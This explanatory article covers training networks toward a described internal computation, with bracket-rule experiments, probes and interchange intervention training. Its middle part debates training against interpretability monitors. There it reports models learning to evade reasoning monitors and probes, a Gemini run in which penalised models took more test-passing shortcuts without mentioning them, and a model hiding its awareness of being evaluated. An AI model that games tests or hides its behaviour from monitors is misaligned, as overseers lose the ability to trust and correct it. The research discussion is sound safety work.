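# Training AI models toward a described internal computation

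## What does it mean to train toward a described computation?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes examples, and an automatic procedure scores its outputs and adjusts the weights to improve the scores. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network computes between input and output, usually after training is over. To train a model toward a described computation, designers first state the internal procedure they want it to use, called the *intended computation*, and then push the model toward it while its weights are still changing.

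In ordinary training the push comes from a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives it 0.99 incurs a loss of about 0.01. The average over all training examples is a function L(w) of the weights w. Its gradient, ∇L(w), lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way,

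w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples. Two networks that give identical outputs on every example therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. If the outputs are already perfect, the loss does not favor either network.

### Two rules for brackets

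In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, for example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to accept or reject strings of round brackets. One possible rule, Equal-Count, accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The other, Nested, also requires each closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening one. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, Equal-Count requires o(n) = c(n), and Nested also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

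Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree about "))((", which has two brackets of each kind but begins with a closing bracket that has nothing to close. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of their million training examples, so a network could reach perfect accuracy on those examples with either rule. The missing strings are *diverging inputs*, meaning inputs on which two algorithms that agree on the training data give different answers.

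The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, varying the number of layers, the starting weights, the order of the data and a few other settings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. But on 1,000 diverging inputs, the networks split into distinct groups, with one group accepting nearly all of the inputs and another rejecting most. One-layer networks never learned Nested, while networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the random seed.

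On the diverging inputs, a few one-layer networks used only the first symbol and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in the training data, yet these networks made almost no mistakes there. Li and colleagues suspect that the mechanism was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, an accurate description of how a model works on its training data can be wrong for other inputs.

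This ambiguity also arises in English grammar. The same researchers trained 79 language models to turn English statements into questions, using examples in which moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results on a sentence like "The boy who is smiling can sing", where the first rule yields "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" These models also split into two groups.

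### What a description refers to

A designer needs words for what is inside the network to ask for one rule over the other. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. In the bracket networks, each position in the string has a list of 64 activations, which each layer updates.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations. Suppose a researcher records the activations at the end of many strings and labels each string by whether closing brackets ever outnumbered opening ones. The probe takes a weighted sum of the 64 activations and converts it to a probability. The researcher adjusts the probe's own weights until the probabilities match the labels. If the probe also works on new strings, the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

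A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a language model trained on basic arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. The model learns both the arithmetic and the voice. Goodfire's tool breaks the resulting weight change down by feature. Some of the features relate to mathematics, some to pirate speech, and one to transitional phrases that begin with "So".

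A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) work with the induction circuit, a well-known circuit that continues repeated text. It is made up of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Suppose "the cat" has appeared once and "the" comes up again. Heads in an early layer have recorded which word came before each word, and a head in a later layer uses this to find "cat", the word that followed the earlier "the", and copy it.

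A *mechanistic description* combines such parts by stating which internal variables a network computes, where it computes them, and how they produce the output. In a description for Nested, the first layer might compute a running tally, o(j) − c(j), and the second layer might record whether the tally has ever dropped below zero. The network would then accept the string if the final tally is zero and the tally never dropped below zero. The description for Equal-Count is the same without the record of drops. A designer who wants Nested can therefore train the network to compute that record as an extra internal variable, even though no training example requires it.

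### Monitors, targets and signatures

A probe can be used as a *monitor* or as a *training target*. A monitor reads the model's internals to detect something and has no influence on training. For example, a researcher could run the probe for dropped tallies on all 270 finished networks and set aside those in which it detects nothing. When the probe is a training target, the designer adds its error to the loss, so every gradient step favours weights that make the probe output the wanted variable. A good reading is then weaker evidence because training optimised for it, and researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

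An interpretability tool detects a signature of a computation, and the signature can change while the computation stays the same. The bracket networks show how weak the link between the two can be. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, distinguish positions where the tally is below zero from the other positions. Such heads appear to implement the Nested rule, and networks that have them on training strings usually go on to apply Nested to the diverging inputs. But when the researchers disabled heads of this sort, they found that some types had been working against the Nested rule. A loss that rewarded the attention pattern might therefore produce the pattern without reliably producing the rule.

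A network can also perform a task well without showing the expected internal pattern. The textbook way to check that brackets of several types match is to use a stack, a list of the opening brackets not yet closed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found that transformers which handle such strings of brackets almost perfectly do not typically show stack-like attention. A designer who required that attention pattern as evidence of a correct algorithm would have rejected networks that worked.

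### How a description can enter training

There are four main routes.

- A loss on internals adds to the output loss a second term that grows as the activations or attention depart from the description; *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* used one to encourage more balanced attention, and the networks then coped better with longer strings.
- A change to the forward pass or the gradient alters the training computation itself, for instance by adding a feature to the activations while the model trains, or by filtering a weight update so that the model learns the arithmetic and not the pirate voice.
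- A reward, in reinforcement learning, is a score for what the model does, and a probe can supply part of it, as in Goodfire's work on reducing false statements by language models.
- A choice of data leaves the loss alone and selects or reweights examples so that training is likelier to arrive at the intended algorithm, which Wang and Murfet attempted on the bracket task.

These routes require different amounts of knowledge. A reward requires only a probe that works. For a loss that compares a network with the full description of Nested, the designer has to be able to write out that description and specify which activations should hold which variable. Goodfire places this kind of training between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and knowing how to write the program by hand.

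### Where the idea came from

In a 2021 post on what he called training stories, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger named the described target a *training goal*. A training story is an account of why a training process should yield a safe model. It starts from the training goal, which is a mechanistic description of the desired model, with reasons why such a model would be good. For an image classifier, "it recognises cats by the same visual cues that people use" comes closer to a training goal than "it labels cats correctly", which would not qualify because a classifier could get the labels right by relying on the sofas cats tend to sit on.

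Hubinger had argued for mechanistic definitions earlier that year, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He was discussing whether training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning one that internally searches for ways to achieve some objective. An optimiser can also be defined by its behaviour, as anything usefully described as pursuing a goal. Hubinger objected that this behavioural definition doesn't help estimate how likely training is to produce an optimiser, because that requires knowing what an optimiser looks like inside. However, stating a training goal does not by itself change how a developer trains a model. The developer can still train on outputs alone and argue that the resulting model will probably fit the goal.

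John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022) proposed a much more direct approach, in which developers would write the target into the network themselves. Wentworth assumed that an advanced model will form an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and that it will develop a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. With good enough interpretability tools, developers would find both the concept and the search process, then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. Wentworth expected that they would have to repeat this throughout training, starting when the search was only partly formed.

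The plan is attractive because it removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a model ends up with a different objective from the one its training rewarded. It doesn't make choosing a good objective any easier, and Wentworth did not think it was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Most of the objections in the comments were to the second assumption. One commenter pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a search that could serve any goal with specialised shortcuts that help only with winning. If Stockfish were redirected to keep as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts, including its table of solved endgames, would become useless. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whatever the start and finish. Both examples are sound,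 and together they suggest that the plan works to the extent that a model's competence can be separated from its objective. Nobody knew how separable the two were in the systems in question. Another commenter made the more practical objection that the plan has no use for partial understanding, because a developer who can read a few concepts but cannot locate the search has nothing to rewire.

### How complete the descriptions are

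The field currently has only a partial understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding their mechanisms. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already builds monitors on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey gives two other reasons for the change: the team needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress.

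*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating activations into text. One language model writes a description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented internally that it was being evaluated but did not say so. The descriptions report what information is present at one point in the network, but not the steps that lead from there to the answer. The training also does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful.

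*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. The standard view had been that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers must first separate them with a second model. If Cammarata is right, designers could point to parts of the network directly, but they would still have to work out how those parts combine. For large language models, this is the knowledge designers most often lack. Today they can often find a direction for a concept and train on it, but they can seldom write out the surrounding procedure as they can for brackets.

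## Why make the description a target instead of keeping it as a test?

A designer who wants the Nested rule can use the probe for dropped tallies either to select among finished networks or to train new ones. Researchers have debated this choice mostly for language models, where the designer wants an honest model and has an imperfect detector of dishonesty.

### The case for a target

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that some aims are much easier to state in terms of a model's internals. For example, a developer may want a model to refuse a dangerous request because it is dangerous, not because the model has worked out that someone is testing it. Either reason leads the model to refuse in every test, so a score based on outputs can't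 distinguish them. A probe that detects whether the model believes it is being tested at least gives the developer something to train on.

Nanda adds that all training relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. When people rate a chatbot's answers, for instance, their ratings stand in for quality, and a model can sometimes raise them through flattery. The current convention is that developers may train on proxies based on behaviour but not on the model's written reasoning, and few have tried training on internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and internals differently. Nobody has established whether one is safer to train on than the other.

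Nanda concludes from these premises only that researchers should find out whether training on internals would be a net benefit in the most capable models, which he does not know. He also thought that AI companies were unlikely to adopt it soon, because their training software is hard to modify. A commenter disagreed, estimating that the change would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be easier than the other methods.

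One can accept the comparison with ordinary training and draw the opposite conclusion. John Wentworth, who proposed rewiring a model's search process, objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 essay, calls this position consistent but rejects it (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning). The essay argues that current models mostly do what their developers and users intend, partly because they were trained on proxies. That is some evidence for the method, but those proxies were based on outputs, and people can still check these models fairly well.

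### The case for a test

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the main objection in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so the training also makes the model's thoughts harder to interpret.

Suppose a model lies in 100 out of 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 90 of the lies. If training removes those 90 lies and changes nothing else, the model becomes more honest, but the detector catches none of the 10 lies that remain. If training instead turns the 90 into lies that the detector misses, the model still lies in 100 answers. The detector's output is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only that output can't tell whether the model became more honest.

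A model has an incentive to break a rule despite a detector whenever the expected reward for breaking it, after penalties, is higher than the reward for following it (Baum, 2026, *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*). More training can then make the model better at avoiding detection. In experiments, models have learned to evade monitors of their written reasoning and, in some settings, probes of their activations.

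The writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a general prohibition in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is that developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on the tool they use to learn that method. He argues that developers need the tool to detect misbehaviour, and that training on its readings teaches the model to defeat it. Even if the training improves the model's behaviour somewhat, the developers can no longer tell how much.

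Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, argued that this loss might be worse for internals than for behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning that led to it, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing earlier to check. If signs of bad behaviour then disappear, one obvious explanation is that the activations now hide it. Schoen also worried that companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes such hiding.

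The strength of this objection depends on how useful interpretability is as a test. Early in 2026, Nanda doubted that it was much use. He trusted no lie detector and considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental. His doubts are now a weaker reply to the objection. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on tools that read activations and will lose more if training makes those tools unreliable.

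### An accidental penalty at Google

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of what can happen to such a signal. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, and openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%.

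The model was still taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail about the run, which was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words related to shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run.

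A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. The reasoning was still some evidence, though worse than before, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The result also concerns text rather than activations. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and otherwise work the same way, but activations are part of the computation that produces the answer. They may therefore be harder to change without changing that computation, though Google's run can't show whether they are.

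### What a passed test is worth

MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that discarding models that fail a test is different in kind from training on the test, even though both select for models that pass. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. If developers use the test only at the end, half of the models that pass are aligned. Suppose also that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass. Training on the test would probably make that change in the misaligned models, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall back to about 10%.

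MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize. The first passer-by who doesn't speak French looks up the translation and collects the money. Both use the same test, but only Bob gives people a reason and an opportunity to prepare for it.

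The same calculation applies to a test for an intended computation. Assume, purely for illustration, that 10% of runs yield the intended computation and that the test passes 95% of those runs and 20% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a run which passes has the intended computation is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.095 / 0.275 ≈ 34.5%.

Suppose developers now train on the test, and this raises the pass rate of runs without the intended computation from 20% to 90%. If the share of runs with the intended computation stays at 10%, a run that passes has only a 10.5% chance of having it. If the training also works as hoped and raises that share to 40%, the chance is 41.3%, which is higher than when the test is held back.

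| Use of the test | Runs with the intended computation | Other runs that pass | Chance that a passing run has it | Average runs per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the end | 10% | 20% | 34.5% | 3.6 |
| In training, without changing the computation | 10% | 90% | 10.5% | 1.1 |
| In training, with more intended computations | 40% | 90% | 41.3% | 1.1 |

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, gives the general rule in terms of odds. The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the pass rate of good models and divided by the pass rate of bad ones. Training on the test can improve the odds before the test but make the test worse at separating good models from bad ones, so it helps only if the improvement outweighs the loss. With the figures above, training must raise the share of intended computations from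 10% to one third just to match the result without training. That is a demanding requirement, and developers can't use the spoiled test to check whether they have met it.

Another point in the reply is that testing at the end only helps developers who can discard failed models. In the example, they would need between three and four runs on average to get one pass. A developer who can do only one run may be left with nothing but a failed model, so it makes sense for them to care more about the share of runs that come out right. A weak model early in training may also be unable to cheat on a test that it could easily cheat on later, so the test could work well as a target early on even if it would work poorly as a final test. This could help if a model's early values tend to persist, which is suggested in the reply but not demonstrated.

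Retesting works less well when the attempts are alike. MacDermott's example treats each training idea as an independent draw, but commenters noted that ideas from one research community probably share their flaws. If none of the ideas work, discarding the attempts that fail the test won't help. MacDermott accepts that the method is only useful when some ideas work and others don't, and that a poor test and a low success rate together give little protection. For example, if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

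### Keeping a different test in reserve

The two cases are compatible if developers have more than one test. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that developers who train on one measure of good behaviour should keep others for validation and not train on anything remotely similar to them.

A second test helps much more if it differs enough from the first that training on the first doesn't spoil it. In the favourable case above, training on the first test lifts the intended share to 40%. Suppose a second test is as accurate as the first was before training and makes its mistakes independently. A run that passes both then has a 77% chance of being right, slightly better than the 71.5% from holding both tests back, and it takes about two runs to get a pass instead of eight. If training on the first test spoils the second as much as the first, a run that passes both has only a 42.6% chance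 of being right.

Nanda replied to Schoen that researchers can test a model's internals in many different ways. If training stops a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, from working, a nonlinear probe may still work. If training stops probes in general from working, researchers may still be able to use activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Developers could train with one family of tools and test with another. The proposal is sensible, but Nanda presented it as a possibility that researchers need to investigate. An English description of activations and a probe's score may look like very different evidence, but both may fail if they depend on the same direction in the activations.

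Nanda also expects that how developers train on a probe will affect whether later probes work. If they keep the probe fixed, the model may learn to avoid only that probe, and a new one trained afterwards may well work. If they retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, the model has to avoid each new version, which could eventually make the concept hard for any probe to find. One commenter doubted this, arguing that a model that had avoided one linear probe by shifting its representation linearly would probably keep doing so, and a new probe could find the concept again. Nanda replied that repeated retraining creates much more pressure against the concept being readable at all.

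A test can lose some of its independence even if it never enters the loss. Mowshowitz points out that when developers use a monitor's findings to repair a training environment, they tend to remove the cheating it detects and leave the cheating it misses. OpenAI researchers had raised the same concern about their own monitor of written reasoning, though they had not yet found evidence of the effect. MacDermott concedes that developers usually use earlier scores to choose their next attempt rather than choosing at random. He expects the resulting distortion to be much smaller than under gradient descent, as it is with ordinary validation in machine learning.

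### Separating the reward from what it reads

Another reply is that training on internals is less dangerous if the reward can't directly change the part of the system it is read from. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, gives human compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is out of sight. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to something inside a person's learned beliefs, much as a probe reads activations.

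In Byrnes's account, people mostly don't escape the unpleasant feeling by learning not to notice that someone is suffering, because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, while rewards change how much a person wants a given thought or plan. The reward system uses beliefs as input but does not change them.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a footnote that weakens the claim. A system might already have two deceptive plans, one that sets off a detector and one that doesn't. The reward would not create the undetected plan, but it would reinforce that plan if the system happened to try it. The system could also reach such a plan gradually if partial steps toward it earned some reward. Separation therefore removes the direct pressure on the detector but leaves some indirect pressure.

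Current language models have no comparable division between beliefs and desires, and Byrnes thinks that simply training them on interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea. A commenter suggested using such rewards to update only the parameters responsible for desires, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether such parameters exist or how to create them without making the model less capable. For now, Byrnes's condition is more useful for comparing methods.

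*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 essay, makes that comparison. It accepts Yudkowsky's point but notes that methods can differ greatly in how much good behaviour they gain for a given loss of interpretability. It ranks letting gradients pass through the probe as worst, because the gradients show which small shift in the activations would lower the score, and the model can learn such a shift more easily than a new way of working. Using the score only as a reward is better, reading it from a frozen copy of the model is better still, and Byrnes's separation is best. The essay adds that its argument for probe rewards would probably fail against a superintelligence actively trying to defeat the probe.

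### Does a positive target avoid the objection?

Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's warnings are about detecting bad thoughts, whereas a designer who trains toward a mechanistic description wants the described computation to be present. Rewording a penalty as a reward doesn't, by itself, change the training. If a probe classifies activations as "honest" or "lying", the two probabilities add up to one, so rewarding "honest" is the same as penalising "lying". Both give the same loss and gradient, and the model has the same ways to satisfy them without becoming honest.

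A positive target can help if the task doesn't reward the model for working against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses Google DeepMind research that classified rewards for written reasoning by whether they conflict with, support, or are unrelated to the reward for the output. Training with conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor, and the models had difficulty satisfying both. The researchers predicted that unrelated rewards would not cause this harm and that supporting rewards would make the reasoning easier to monitor. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts conflicts with a task that rewards taking them. But on the bracket task, Nested and Equal-Count both score perfectly on the training strings, so a network can adopt Nested without making its outputs on those strings less accurate.

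Some evidence also suggests that developers can train for a desirable property and still keep a detector as a test. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure requires no monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, so monitors remain available as tests. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This evidence again concerns text rather than internal computation, and reasoning that predicts the output well may not be what produced it.

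That gap is the main remaining weakness of a positive target for internals. Suppose the designer of the bracket network trains it until the probe reads the record of dropped tallies perfectly. The network could compute the record without using it and still accept strings by Equal-Count. This failure doesn't require deception. To rule it out, the target must also cover the connection between the record and the answer. If the designer switches the record from "never dropped" to "dropped" while the network is processing a valid string, the network should reject the string.

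## How can a network be trained to match a causal model?

We can test the bracket network by switching its record of drops and checking its answer. *Interchange intervention training* turns that test into a loss. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) introduced the method.

The designer first writes the description as a *causal model*, a small diagram of variables and rules for computing the answer. The description of Nested has two internal variables, the final tally and the record of drops.

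### Swapping one value

The designer then assigns each variable to a *site*, a group of activations that should hold it. In the bracket network, 32 of the 64 activations at the last position might hold the tally and the other 32 the record. An *interchange intervention* replaces the value at a site with the value from a different input:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the activations at the site.
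2. Run the network on another input, the base, and overwrite the site with the saved activations.
3. Let the rest of the network finish, and note its output.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model, and compare the two outputs.

Suppose the base is "(())" and the source is "()))", whose tally drops below zero at the third symbol and ends at −2. If the designer copies only the record from the source into the base, the causal model has a final tally of zero and a record of "dropped", so it rejects. A network that uses Equal-Count and ignores the record still accepts, so the training penalises it.

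Both rules accept the first string and reject the second, so neither string is a diverging input. But the swap creates a combination that otherwise arises only from strings like "))((", which Li and colleagues kept out of their training data. The causal model gives the right answer for that combination, so a designer can in principle train for Nested over Equal-Count without any diverging inputs.

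### The loss

The complete loss adds a penalty for mismatched swaps to the ordinary loss on outputs:

L(w) = L_task(w) + λ Σ_V Σ_(b,s) ℓ( C(b; V ← s), N_w(b; Π(V) ← s) )

Here w is the network's weights, L_task is the ordinary loss, and λ sets how much the swaps count. The sums run over the internal variables V of the causal model and over pairs of a base input b and a source input s. C(b; V ← s) is the causal model's output on b when V has the value it would have on s. Π(V) is the site assigned to V, and N_w(b; Π(V) ← s) is the network's output on b after the corresponding swap at that site. The function ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are. For a classifier, it can be the usual negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the causal model's answer.

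The swapped activations depend on the weights, so the gradient flows back through the runs on both the source and base inputs. One training step can therefore change both how the network computes a variable and how it uses that variable, whereas a probe loss only trains the network to make the variable readable.

*Interchange accuracy* is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of input pairs, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs.

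If the swap penalty summed over all pairs is zero, every term must be zero, because none can be negative, so interchange accuracy is 100%. The causal model is then a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that swapping any one of the model's variables has the same effect in both. Accuracy can also be 100% when the penalty is above zero, because a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.53 counts as correct but still incurs a loss. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy on a sample of pairs supports the match for those pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

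### An example by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true and 0 for false. The causal model copies x₁ into a variable V₁ and x₂ into V₂, then outputs true if both are true. The network has two internal values, h₁ for V₁ and h₂ for V₂:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

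z = h₁ + h₂ − 1

It answers true if z is above zero.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | z | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are correct, but the network doesn't follow the causal model, because it relies on two crossed connections that the causal model doesn't have. When both inputs are true, h₁ and h₂ add up to 1.05, of which 0.10 comes from these connections, each with a weight of 0.05. Without them the sum would be 0.95 and the answer would be false.

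Swaps reveal this reliance. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, so with two variables there are 32 swaps. For each variable, the causal model outputs true after four of the 16 swaps. The network also outputs true for only one of those four, where h₁ = 0.50 and h₂ = 0.55. In the other three, z is 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0, 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0, or 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, and the network outputs false. It matches the causal model on every other swap, so it fails six of the 32, three for each variable, and its interchange accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

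That number is misleadingly high, because in 24 of the 32 swaps the causal model gives the same answer as it would on the base without a swap. A network that computed AND elsewhere, without using either site, would therefore score 75%. This network is right on only four of the eight swaps that change the answer.

For the training step, take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and swap h₁. The network now has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.50, a combination that no input produces. The causal model outputs true, but z is −0.05. If the probability of "true" is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.4875. The updated weights in the paper match one step of gradient descent on −log σ(z) with η = 0.1. Each weight changes by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4875) ≈ 0.0512 times its effect on z:

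- The constant term goes from −1 to −0.9488.
- The weight from x₁ to h₁ goes from 0.45 to 0.5012, because x₁ is true in the source.
- The weight from x₂ to h₂ goes from 0.50 to 0.5512, because x₂ is true in the base.
- The weights on h₁ and h₂ in the formula for z go from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256.
- The crossed weights stay at 0.05, because the inputs they multiply are both zero here.

The same swap now gives z = 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 ≈ 0.13, so the network answers true. This is the lowest z among the swaps that should give true, and the highest among those that should give false is about −0.28. All 32 swaps are now correct, as are the four ordinary answers.

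The crossed weights are still there, so h₁ still contains a trace of x₂, but the network no longer needs that trace to reach the right answer. The loss is still above zero because the network gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.53 in the hardest case.

### Tests on new combinations

The AND network has only four possible inputs, so a better internal computation can't improve its answers. Geiger and colleagues used their three main experiments to test whether a better internal computation would help on inputs unlike those in training.

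Each image in the first task is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 selects the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 selects the bottom-right. An image-recognition network has to identify the selected digit. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions. For example, 2 never appears at the top right, though it appears elsewhere. The causal model has one variable for each of the four digits, and the sites are the four quadrants of an early layer in the network.

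The researchers compared swap training with ordinary training, with a probe loss that trains the network to make each digit readable from its quadrant, and with data augmentation. To augment the data, they cut quadrants out of some images, pasted them into others and used the causal model to label the results.

| Training | Correct answers, training images | Correct answers, new combinations | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, new combinations |
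| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Probe loss | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Swaps | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Swaps and probe loss | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| Swaps within the same quadrant only | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

Ordinary training failed completely on the new combinations, and the probe loss alone didn't help. Swap training worked, but it beat data augmentation by only three percentage points. Data augmentation therefore achieved most of the gain over ordinary training without intervening on the network's internals, at least in a task where the inputs are so easy to cut up.

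The last row suggests that the training helped because the swaps created combinations missing from the training images. The successful version also moved activations between quadrants, for example from the bottom left to the top right. When the researchers allowed swaps only within the same quadrant, accuracy on new combinations fell to almost nothing, even though interchange accuracy on training images was nearly perfect and the highest of all versions. No training image has a 2 at the top right, so a swap within that quadrant can never put one there.

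In the second task, a network reads a command, such as one to walk to a small yellow cylinder, and outputs the actions that take an agent to that object in a grid world. The causal model has variables for the object's size, colour and shape and for its horizontal and vertical distance. In one test, the target is a yellow square after training on yellow circles and red squares. In another, it is a small cylinder after training on big ones. A third test places the object in a new direction, and a fourth requires more actions than any training example. An output counts as correct only if every action in the sequence is correct, and the results are averages over three runs.

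| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Probe loss | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| Swaps | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
| Swaps and probe loss | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

Here the two internal losses worked much better together than separately. Networks trained with both mostly solved the new combinations of familiar attributes, but not the new directions and lengths.

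The third task shows most clearly that correct answers don't guarantee the intended computation. The language model BERT had to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model has one variable, the relation between the sentences' verb phrases, including their objects. When this variable was placed in the sixth layer or later, swap training brought both accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but its interchange accuracy was very low. The augmented model therefore did not store the relation at the chosen site in the way the causal model requires, though it may have computed it elsewhere.

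### Parts outside the circuit

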